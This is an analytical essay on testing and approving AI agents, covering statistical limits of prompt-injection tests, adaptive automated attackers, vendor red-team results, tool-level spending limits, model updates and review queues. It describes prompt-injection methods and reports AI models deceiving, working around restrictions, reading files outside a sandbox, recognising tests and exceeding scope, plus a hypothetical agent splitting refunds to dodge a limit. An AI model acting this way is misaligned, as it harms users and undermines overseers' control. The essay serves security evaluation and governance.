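Duke University's health system has a process that could eventually produce better evidence. Its clinicians use a language model to search and summarise patient records, and can save instructions for a task and share them with colleagues. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes how these tasks are shared more widely in stages. A clinician can use a personal task straight away but must check the result each time. Before a limited launch to about 6–20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. Wider use requires central approval and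 continuing automated checks.

By the end of the study, two tasks had completed approval for the whole health system, and the rest remained limited to individuals or small groups. The evaluations may have opened the whole system to those two tasks, held back the others, or both. Judging this requires knowing how many of the other teams wanted to expand. Duke already logs every use of every task, including its cost, response time and user feedback. If it also recorded when each team asked for wider access and what the evaluators found, it could compare tasks that passed quickly with similar ones that had to wait.

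## Whether a test can show that an agent is safe enough to approve

In the invented example of 100 agents awaiting approval, the approver could calculate her remaining risk because she knew that the test found 80% of serious flaws. Real approvers seldom know what share of serious flaws a test finds, so when an agent passes, they have to judge how much to trust the result. If they are as worried afterwards as before, the testing has taken time without bringing the launch closer.

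### Why agents are harder to test than ordinary software

The retailer's refund tool is ordinary software, so it handles the same request the same way every time. If it should pay refunds up to £30 and refuse anything larger, a tester can try £30.00 and £30.01, add some odd inputs such as a negative sum, and read the code to check that nothing else affects the outcome.

The agent that operates the tool is much less predictable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may ignore a malicious email once and obey an identical one later. Testers therefore have to repeat each attack and count how often it works. They also can't test every possible input, because customers can write anything, in any language, and attach files. The refund tool's mistakes are likely to cluster around £30, but nobody knows which emails will cause the agent to make a mistake.

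Testing is also difficult because no one has fully specified what the agent should do. Suppose a customer asks for a partial refund because a present arrived two days late. Two experienced clerks might handle this differently and both be right. A tester can check that the agent sent no money to a stranger, but cannot check every reply this way because no one has written rules that cover them all.

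*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, May 2026) describes companies with this problem. The study, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies that use AI to develop software. At four of these companies, agents could do more in experiments than the company used them for in everyday work.

One of the four organisations is subject to safety regulation. Its experimental agents broke a possible malfunction down into scenarios, judged how severe each would be and drew up a table of requirements. Any tool for safety-related use needed documented limits on its behaviour, and a system whose output varied could not meet that requirement. A participant explained that people in such fields need to know "what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

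Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this problem "qualification absence". The companies could qualify an agent's work by having a person read it, but they had no automated check to replace that reader in tasks where running the code or applying fixed rules does not show whether the result is right. One company already required two people to evaluate each code review, and human checking becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more.

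The study is about correctness rather than attacks, but an approver worried about prompt injection has a similar problem. The study is also small, and it found its companies through professional networks that favoured people who already knew AI well. A better test would not have brought all four companies' agents into production. Two companies were still evaluating theirs, and some agents lacked information that their companies' developers had.

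### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers send the retailer's agent 300 emails with hidden instructions, and every attack fails. The agent might be immune, or it might have a small weakness that the testers happened to miss. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

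(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true success rate were higher than 1%, the testers would have had less than a one in 20 chance of seeing all 300 attacks fail. A quick way to estimate this 1% limit is to divide three by the number of failed attacks.

A 1% risk per email grows when an attacker can send more than one. With 100 independent tries at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table gives the same calculation for tests of other sizes.

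| Attacks tried, all of which failed | Upper bound on success per attempt | Upper bound on at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These are upper bounds, so the agent may be much safer than they suggest, but the approver can't tell whether it is from a test in which all 300 attacks failed. Testers would need about 5,800 failed attacks, with no successes, to lower the upper bound on the attacker's chance over 100 tries to 5%.

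Running 5,800 emails through a copy of the agent is fairly easy, but writing 5,800 that are really different is harder. If the 300 emails were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and the idea decides whether an attack works, the testers have in effect tried ten attacks, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the developers then fix the weakness and run the same emails again, they can't go back to claiming 1% even if all 300 fail, because they designed the repair after seeing the successful email and may have blocked little else. They need new attacks to test whether the repair blocks more than that email.

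### Attackers who adapt

Even the 1% bound holds only if real attacks resemble those in the test. An attacker who gets a refusal can change the wording, try again and keep whatever brings the agent closer to paying out. The 50th email may therefore be much more likely to succeed than the first, but the calculation uses the same probability for every email.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, adapting their attacks to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

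Recent models show a similar effect. Anthropic publishes an account of its tests with each major release of its Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, includes tests by Gray Swan, an outside security company. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker to hide instructions in material that a coding agent reads, and gave the attacker 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

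The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios breached at least once. All three models reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, extra safeguard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
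| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |

A company that tested Opus 5 with only the older attacker would have put the attack success rate below 3%, but a better attacker raised it to 91% against the same model. The extra safeguard, which inspects incoming material for hidden instructions, greatly reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 but made little difference to the number of scenarios breached. The number of scenarios matters more if one success is enough to do the damage.

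The test conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the measurement, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with every attempt. Someone who wants to rob the retailer can't practise on its agent in private, but they could build a similar agent on the same model and practise on that.

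### How well current models resist prompt injection

The best models now do very well against fixed collections of attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Fable 5.1 followed an attack's hidden instruction in 0.1% of single attempts, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

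Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets in the competitions. Targeted models tend to score worse because competitors tailored their attacks to them. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 comes from attacks that people wrote for other models.

OpenAI's results also look strong. In October it put GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The lower figure means that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. It is more relevant to the retailer, because indirect attacks arrive in outside material that an agent processes. Anthropic and OpenAI use different attacks, so their percentages don't show which company's models are safer.

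The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that every attack failed across 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 used a web browser. However, Gray Swan's stronger attacker breached the same model in all 40 coding scenarios. Both results can be right, because a model's resistance depends on the task, the surrounding safeguards and the attacker's skill.

Results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 varied even more. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in February that attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th, at least one attempt had succeeded 78.6% of the time. With an independent 17.8% chance on each attempt, attackers would have reached that rate after eight attempts. Attacks evidently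 succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others, so an average over many scenarios may be a poor guide to the risk for any one company's agent.

Models have improved quickly in this setting. Gray Swan's attacker had 200 tries at each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Fable 5.1, and only two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, even though the attacker had trained directly on those scenarios. This is better evidence of progress than a high score on a fixed benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models already scored too close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests for the results to be informative, so OpenAI trained its own automated attacker.

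Official advice is still to assume that some attacks will get through. According to the blog Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) compares it with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

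### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An approver who accepts the NCSC's warning can still approve an agent. If a hijacked agent can do little harm, she does not need to know exactly how often an attacker can hijack it.

Suppose the retailer's refund tool pays at most £30 per refund and £500 per day. An attacker can then take no more than £500 a day through refunds, even if every attack succeeds. Because the limits are in the refund tool and not in the model's instructions, testers can check them as reliably as any other software. The approver can then decide whether the company could bear losing £500 a day until somebody noticed.

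With the £30 limit, an attacker needs 34 refunds to take £1,000. If 1% of attacks succeed, the attacker has to send about 3,400 emails on average, which the retailer would probably notice. If 57% succeed, as they did for Gray Swan's stronger attacker against Fable 5.1's coding agent, the average falls to about 60. The retailer could easily overlook that many, although the daily limit would still spread the theft over at least two days. The retailer should therefore set its limits on the assumption that attackers will be good at hijacking the agent.

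Some kinds of harm are harder to limit. An agent that can read every order and send emails could leak the whole customer list in one message, and a daily limit on refunds would not prevent it. The retailer can deal with this fairly easily by letting the agent see only the orders of the customer who wrote in. But an assistant that searches a manager's inbox and replies on her behalf needs both private data and the ability to send messages, and Anthropic considers any agent with both to be exposed.

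Removing either permission would make the assistant much less useful, which is what critics of review mean when they complain that agents launch with reduced abilities. Limits therefore work best for narrow tasks such as small refunds. For agents that need broad access, the approver has to rely more on attack tests, although these tests leave her with the most doubt in cases where one successful attack could do the most harm.

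### How far companies trust automated tests

Companies can save time by letting automated tests decide, without human review, whether an agent's change to a live system may go ahead. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 VentureBeat survey, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed some such changes on automated results alone or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56%, and the share who expected to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%.

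The August survey had 140 respondents, 16% of whom had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is calculated from roughly 118 people. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026). Even with random samples of this size, the margin of error on the 19-point fall would be at least 12 points. VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the two surveys asked separate groups.

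People with the final say on buying AI also made up more of the sample in August (53%) than in July (44%). But the share fell within this group too, from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix of respondents does not explain the fall.

Adding a figure for June makes a lasting trend less certain. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports 66% for that month, from 157 respondents, although this may include organisations without agents. If the three surveys are comparable, the share rose by nine points and then fell by 19 within two months. Companies rarely change how they approve software that quickly, so some of the change probably comes from differences in who answered.

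Respondents had reason to be cautious in August. Of those whose organisations tested before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. Like EMA's figure on delays, this is a share of organisations, so it does not show how many approved systems failed. VentureBeat also did not ask only about security, so many of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

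The July results suggest that companies will act on a test even if it leaves some doubt. Only 13% of respondents said they trusted automated evaluation, yet 75% of those with agents were letting it authorise some changes or planning to. Many limited this to low-risk agents or changes, where a mistake would presumably do little harm. Others may have decided that waiting for a person was worse than the occasional failure, or may have been careless.

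### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the new one may respond differently to the same email, so the 300 earlier failed attacks no longer put a reliable limit on the success rate. Newer models are not always more resistant. According to the developer's blog cozypet, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 before it added safeguards around the model.

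Changing an agent's settings can affect its test results as much as changing its model. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 19.5% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 when the model reasoned before answering, and in 40.3% when it did not. A change in Anthropic's defaults had switched reasoning on in runs that Gray Swan labelled as having it off, and Anthropic had to correct its earlier results.

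Customers may not always know which model is answering. When a filter detects possible hacking content, Fable 5.1 passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. More than half of all attempts against the system succeeded, but a tester who looked only at Fable 5.1's answers would have reported no successful attacks.

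Results can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because attackers improve. When Opus 5 came out, the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It had also changed the filters used during the test, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

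Suppliers now update their models often enough to affect approval. Anthropic published its results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version ten weeks later, on 9 November. A company whose review took two months, about the median delay in the EMA survey, would have had only a week or two with the newest version before its successor arrived. OpenAI also updates models without changing their names. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update, for which it tested prompt injection again.

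A company can avoid surprises by staying on one version of a model for as long as the supplier keeps it available. One company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues needed old versions to reproduce earlier results, and continued access had become a contractual matter. When a change is unavoidable, the company has to test again, as technology leaders recommend in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026). The retailer can rerun its stored emails automatically, but devising new attacks aimed at the new model takes longer.

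### When a model fails its tests

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while 300 failed attacks only limit how common successful ones can be. A failed test therefore gives the approver a clear reason to refuse, and the harm from the delay depends on how soon the developers can offer something better.

The most prominent recent case involves a model developer rather than a company adopting models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty in keeping to authorised tasks.

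Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend when nobody is attacking it, while security tests check what an attacker can make it do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists prompt injection under "robustness" and tests of deception and compliance with restrictions under "alignment".

The retailer's agent could pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose an honest customer is owed £60, and the agent gets round the £30 limit by issuing two refunds of £30. Testing it with malicious emails would not reveal this problem, because no attacker is involved. An agent that never split refunds might still obey a hidden instruction in a complaint. A refund tool that applied the limit to the total refunded on each order would stop the agent from exceeding it, whether the agent was following an attacker or trying too hard to please a customer.

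Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found that the model worked around restrictions to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. An outside partner also caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, behaviour that Anthropic's internal alignment tests had missed.

Alignment tests have another weakness, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in live use. Anthropic found signs that Fable 5.1 sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it. Running more tests does not solve this problem if the model can tell all of them from real work.

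OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Customers therefore got a successor to GPT-6 Astra between two and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. They could still use the existing model, so they went without whatever the newer one would have added during those weeks. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done.

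OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after that system card, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI runs most of these tests itself and decides what counts as a pass, so an approver at another company might reasonably doubt that it would ever hold back its own product. The shelved release gives her some reason to trust a pass from OpenAI more, but she still has to test what her own company has built around the model.

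## Whether skipping the test saves time

A team that launches an agent without testing it and fixes problems as they arise saves the weeks the test would have taken, but it may lose more weeks if it has to withdraw the agent. Which choice is faster on average depends on how likely a serious flaw is, how good the test is and how long a withdrawal lasts.

### The break-even point

Suppose testing adds *T* weeks before launch. Without testing, a serious flaw reaches production with probability *p*, and withdrawing and repairing the system then takes *L* weeks. Testing catches a share *c* of these flaws, and fixing one before launch takes *F* weeks.

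A team that skips the test loses *pL* weeks on average. A team that tests always loses *T* weeks, plus *F* weeks if it finds a flaw and *L* weeks if it misses one. Its average loss is therefore *T* + *p*(*cF* + (1 − *c*)*L*). Comparing the two shows that testing saves time when

*c* × *p* × (*L* − *F*) > *T*

For example, a security test might take four weeks and catch 60% of serious flaws. If a flaw takes four weeks to fix before launch but causes a 40-week delay if it reaches production, catching it early saves 36 weeks. If 30% of agents have a serious flaw, testing avoids an average delay of 0.6 × 0.3 × 36, or about 6.5 weeks per agent, which is a net saving of about 2.5 weeks after the four weeks of testing. If only 10% have one, testing avoids about 2.2 weeks of delay, for a net loss of about 1.8 weeks. Testing breaks even when about 19% of agents have a serious flaw.

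That figure depends heavily on how long the withdrawal lasts. The table keeps the same test and changes only *L*.

| Weeks lost if a flaw reaches production | Probability of a flaw at which testing breaks even |
|---|---|
| 8 | none: testing always loses time |
| 12 | 83% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 40 | 19% |
| 80 | 9% |

If a withdrawal lasts less than about 11 weeks, this test cannot save time on average, even if every agent has a serious flaw. In the earlier example of two retailers, the review took eight weeks and the withdrawal lasted 20. Even though the review was certain to find the flaw and the repair took no extra time, the review would have saved time on average only if the chance of an attack had been above 40%.

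### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the weeks in which the company has no working agent. It leaves out the harm to customers whose addresses have leaked, which remains after the agent returns to service, and any fines or compensation the company may owe. The retailer can convert its own losses into weeks. In an earlier example, the agent saved £5,000 a week and a breach cost £200,000, or 40 weeks of savings. Adding these to a 40-week withdrawal lowers the break-even probability from 19% to 9%. This calculation still excludes any harm to customers that the retailer does not have to pay for.

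False alarms add to the time testing takes. If 30% of agents are flawed, the test wrongly flags one in ten of the sound ones, and the team needs four weeks to clear each false alarm, testing takes another 0.3 weeks per agent on average.

Waiting for the test also delays what a team learns from live use. For example, customers might send photographs of damaged parcels, an input nobody thought to include in the prototype. If launching four weeks earlier would spare the team three weeks of later work, that would cancel the 2.5 weeks saved by testing. The team could learn many of the same things from a restricted deployment, at less risk.

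The formula also assumes that companies discover every serious flaw in production. If they never discover half of them, the average delay per flaw falls from 40 weeks to 20, and the four-week test adds about a week overall, even when 30% of agents are flawed. A company that never notices its agent leaking data loses no time, which is a good reason not to judge a test by time alone.

### Ten months without Recall

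Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of a new line of Windows computers. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to launch it on 18 June. But the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could extract information from its unencrypted database, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

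Microsoft first responded by switching Recall off by default, adding encryption and requiring users to prove their identity. On 13 June it withdrew the general launch. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) said that volunteer testers would get Recall "in the coming weeks". They got it in November 2024, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft finally launches the controversial Recall feature after a long delay* (2025). Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) announced general availability on 25 April 2025, 44 weeks after the planned launch.

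Outsiders apparently had little chance to test Recall before Microsoft announced it. Foley (2024), in *Microsoft Tries Again with Its Recall AI App*, says this was because Microsoft wanted a surprise on launch day. Her firm, Directions on Microsoft (2024), which analyses the company's products, said that Recall appeared to have skipped security review altogether. The firm was judging from outside, however, and Microsoft may have done checks that it did not publicise.

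Microsoft did test Recall afterwards. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes months of design reviews and attacks by an internal team, as well as a penetration test by an outside company.

An earlier test would not have saved all 44 weeks, because Microsoft would still have had to redesign the product. If an eight-week test before the announcement had been certain to find the problem, it would have saved time as long as the redesign then took less than 36 weeks. Microsoft could describe its new architecture by 27 September, 15 weeks after the withdrawal, so an early test would probably have saved time. But nobody outside the company knows how much of the remaining delay was due to repairs and how much to caution after bad publicity.

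The case also gives critics of testing some support. Outside researchers took less than four weeks to expose, before the general launch, problems that Microsoft's own process had missed or tolerated. The long delay did not end the argument about Recall's security either. In 2026 Hagenah reported another way to extract its data, which Microsoft said was within the documented design and not a vulnerability.

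Recall is an unusual case, so it may not show how much time an ordinary company would lose. Microsoft was selling the product to the public and had to satisfy security researchers, while a retailer could repair a faulty internal agent with few people watching.

### Amazon's outages and the checks that followed

Two sets of outages at Amazon lasted hours rather than months. In December 2025, a tool that its cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one of 39 regions. According to The Stack, a technology news site, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon blamed human error in setting access permissions and said the same could have happened with any developer tool.

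Both explanations could be true, because a person usually sets an agent's permissions. Amazon confirmed that it had added safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Financial Times reporting that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. CNBC obtained a note in which a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

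Amazon disputes reports that it then required extra approvals. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they would not. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. It acknowledged only that it had updated its guidance. Both accounts could be accurate if the "controlled friction" applied to all critical changes, whether or not AI was used to make them.

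The December outage is therefore the better example of an organisation adding an approval step after an incident that reportedly involved AI. But the new step was a colleague's review of access, not a security test of an agent.

Such checks are hard to justify on time alone. Suppose a colleague's review takes one hour and catches 60% of the mistakes that would cause a six-hour outage. Even if fixing a mistake beforehand takes no time, the review saves time only if more than 28% of changes contain such a mistake. Amazon presumably also considered the wider harm of an outage, since six hours without a checkout affects every shopper and loses a good deal of revenue, while an hour's wait delays only one engineer's change.

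Recall and the Amazon outages are well known because something went wrong. An agent that was deployed without a review and then worked for two years would not make the news, so cases like these cannot show how often skipping a test leads to trouble. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has the same limitation, although it identifies 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026. Those cases would equal 3.4% of agents if companies had run 10,000 in that period, but 0.03% if they had run a million.

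Cyera, which sells data security software, also found that 188 of the cases involved no outside attacker. Testers who only play the attacker could miss many of these failures.

### How often live agents go wrong

The closest published figure to *p* comes from Sinch, which sells the infrastructure that companies use to send messages and make calls. It surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers at large companies in ten countries in January and February 2026. Among companies with live AI agents for customer communications, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back because of a "governance failure", according to Sinch's *74% of enterprises have rolled back live AI customer communications agents* (2026).

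This is a share of companies, not of agents. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) breaks the answers down by cause, and 30.7% of respondents blamed a leak of personal or other data. Sinch does not report how many agents each company had launched. The table shows what the results would imply for a single agent if every company had launched the same number of agents and each agent failed independently.

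| Agents launched per company | Chance of withdrawing an agent for any cause | Chance of withdrawing it over a data leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 7% |
| 10 | 13% | 4% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% |

With a 40-week withdrawal, the four-week test broke even at a rate of 19%. Only the companies with five agents would be above that, and only if the test was as good at finding false statements and missing records as at finding leaks. However, many of these companies had presumably tested their agents, so the rate without testing could be higher. Respondents also seem to have given only one cause each, so some leaks may have gone unreported at companies that withdrew agents for several reasons.

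Companies that described their guardrails as fully mature were more likely to have withdrawn an agent (81% had done so). Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets them see failures that others miss. They may also run more agents. If each agent has a 13% chance of being withdrawn, the chance of at least one withdrawal is about 74% for a company with 10 agents and about 80% for a company with 12. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence that guardrails don't help.

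Surveys of agents that exceed their scope also produce high figures, but they count much milder events. In another EMA survey, 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). Only 29% reported a measurable impact, and the other 36% caught the problem before it did material harm.

EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 staff that were deploying or evaluating AI agents, according to Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*. Cequence, which sells protection for agents, commissioned the research.

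Its author, Christopher Steffen, also wrote EMA's report for Protegrity on slow reviews. There he argued that governance was holding capable agents back, while here he argues that it lags behind deployment. A company could have both problems if it reviews agents slowly before launch and monitors them poorly afterwards, but each conclusion suits the report's sponsor.

The newer survey also covers abandoned projects, which the older one left out. About 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or discontinued. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or roughly 15% of all pilots. It is unknown whether those agents were dangerous, so the companies may have lost useful agents or avoided failures.

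Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a separate survey, found that 53% of organisations had agents that exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and that 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance collected 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 and analysed them itself.

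Only 8% said that their agents never exceeded their permissions. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, concluded that violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but a respondent who did not choose "never" may have seen only one violation or may not have known whether there were any. The violation could also have been minor. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. Few companies would withdraw an agent for 40 weeks over such an email.

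Neither survey measured how long agents stayed out of service. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents said they needed hours to detect and contain an out-of-scope action, and in the Alliance's, 58% said detection and response took five hours or longer. These times don't include repairing the agent after it was stopped. If most companies can repair an agent within a few weeks, skipping a long test will usually save more time than failures take up. The case for testing would then depend on the harm an agent can do before somebody stops it.

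### Staff who do not wait

While the retailer's agent waits for approval, a clerk can paste a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account and copy out the reply. If 20 clerks each do this with 30 emails a day, they will send 30,000 customer emails to an outside service during a ten-week review. The company's records will show that it has not yet adopted AI, even though its clerks will already be using it without the protections the review was meant to provide.

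A clerk using an unsanctioned chatbot still has to look up the order and issue the refund, so the chatbot replaces only part of the agent. Some staff go further and set up their own agents. In the survey Zenity paid for, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents.

If slow review encourages unsanctioned use, the formula overstates the time that testing saves. In the example with a 30% chance of a flaw, testing saved 2.5 weeks. Suppose an incident from unsanctioned use would also set the retailer back 40 weeks. Testing would then save no time if the wait for it raised the probability of such an incident by just over six percentage points.

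In IBM's annual study of data breaches, the share of breached organisations that had a security incident involving shadow AI (unsanctioned AI use) rose from 20% to 43% in a year, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). These incidents cost an average of $5.39 million, about 8% more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches reported in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Some of the difference may come from the size of the organisations affected, since large companies have more staff to use unapproved tools and more data to lose.

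The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations, all of which had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 43% is therefore weak evidence about organisations in general. If one organisation in ten had a breach that year, about 4% of all organisations would have had both a breach and an incident involving shadow AI. IBM sponsored and analysed the study, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

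IBM's results do not show that slow review causes unsanctioned use. Staff in some organisations may have used unapproved tools because nobody had told them which tools were approved. In IBM's sample, 43% of the organisations had a shadow AI incident and 68% had no AI governance policy in place (35% had none and 33% were still developing one). At least 11% therefore had both, which is at least a quarter of the organisations with an incident.

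Five of the six governance controls that IBM measured in both years also became less common as shadow AI incidents increased. If strict controls were the main reason for unsanctioned use, incidents would be more likely to increase as controls became more common. But the number of controls is a poor measure of delay, just as the number of forms was at the five British hospitals.

No published study appears to have compared the length of reviews with the amount of unsanctioned use. A company could look for a link in its own network logs, which record visits to outside AI services. If clerks visit these services more often while they wait for an agent and stop once they get it, the delay is probably part of the cause. If they keep using them after the launch, they may prefer the outside tool or not know about the approved one, and a faster review would make little difference.

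## How the design of a review changes its speed

A company can often speed up its security review without testing less, because most of a slow review may be spent waiting. The retailer's email agent might need three days of testing but still take two months to approve if the testers are busy with other projects.

### Why a busy team is so slow

Suppose the retailer's security team can complete ten reviews a month, or one every three days. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to decision is

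average time in months = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews the team can complete in a month, and arrivals are the number of projects submitted for review in that month. If capacity is ten and eight projects arrive, a project takes an average of 1/(10 − 8) months, or half a month. If 9.5 arrive, the average is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two months. A 19% increase in work makes the average project take four times as long.

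| Arrivals per month | Average time to decision | Part of it spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 12 days |
| 9 | 30 days | 27 days |
| 9.5 | 60 days | 57 days |
| 9.9 | 300 days | 297 days |

The time grows so quickly because projects arrive unevenly, and a team with almost no spare capacity can't clear the backlog from one busy week before the next begins. A delay like the two-month median in EMA's survey could therefore include only a few days of testing, although EMA did not ask respondents to separate testing time from waiting time.

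Extra testing causes more delay when the team is busier. If each review takes 10% longer, capacity falls from ten reviews a month to about 9.1. With eight projects arriving each month, the average time rises from 15 days to about four weeks. With 9.5 arriving, the team cannot keep up, and the queue grows for as long as projects keep arriving at that rate. Raising capacity from ten reviews a month to 11 would cut the average time at that arrival rate from 60 days to 20.

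The formula assumes that projects arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the team handles them one at a time in order, and that a few reviews take much longer than the rest. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the pattern has lasted long enough for the average to settle. Real teams differ from this, so the exact figures are only illustrative. For example, the average delay with 9.5 arrivals would be about one month instead of two if every review took exactly three days, and it would be longer if every department wanted to launch before Christmas. Delays still rise steeply near full capacity under all of these conditions.

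Many security teams probably work near their limit. *Pervasive security*, a guide from DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, cites a security engineer's figure of one security specialist per 100 developers in large companies.

### Sorting projects by risk

If half of the 9.5 projects are low-risk and skip the queue, 4.75 remain. Their average time falls to 1/(10 − 4.75) months, or about six days, and the team can test each one as thoroughly as before.

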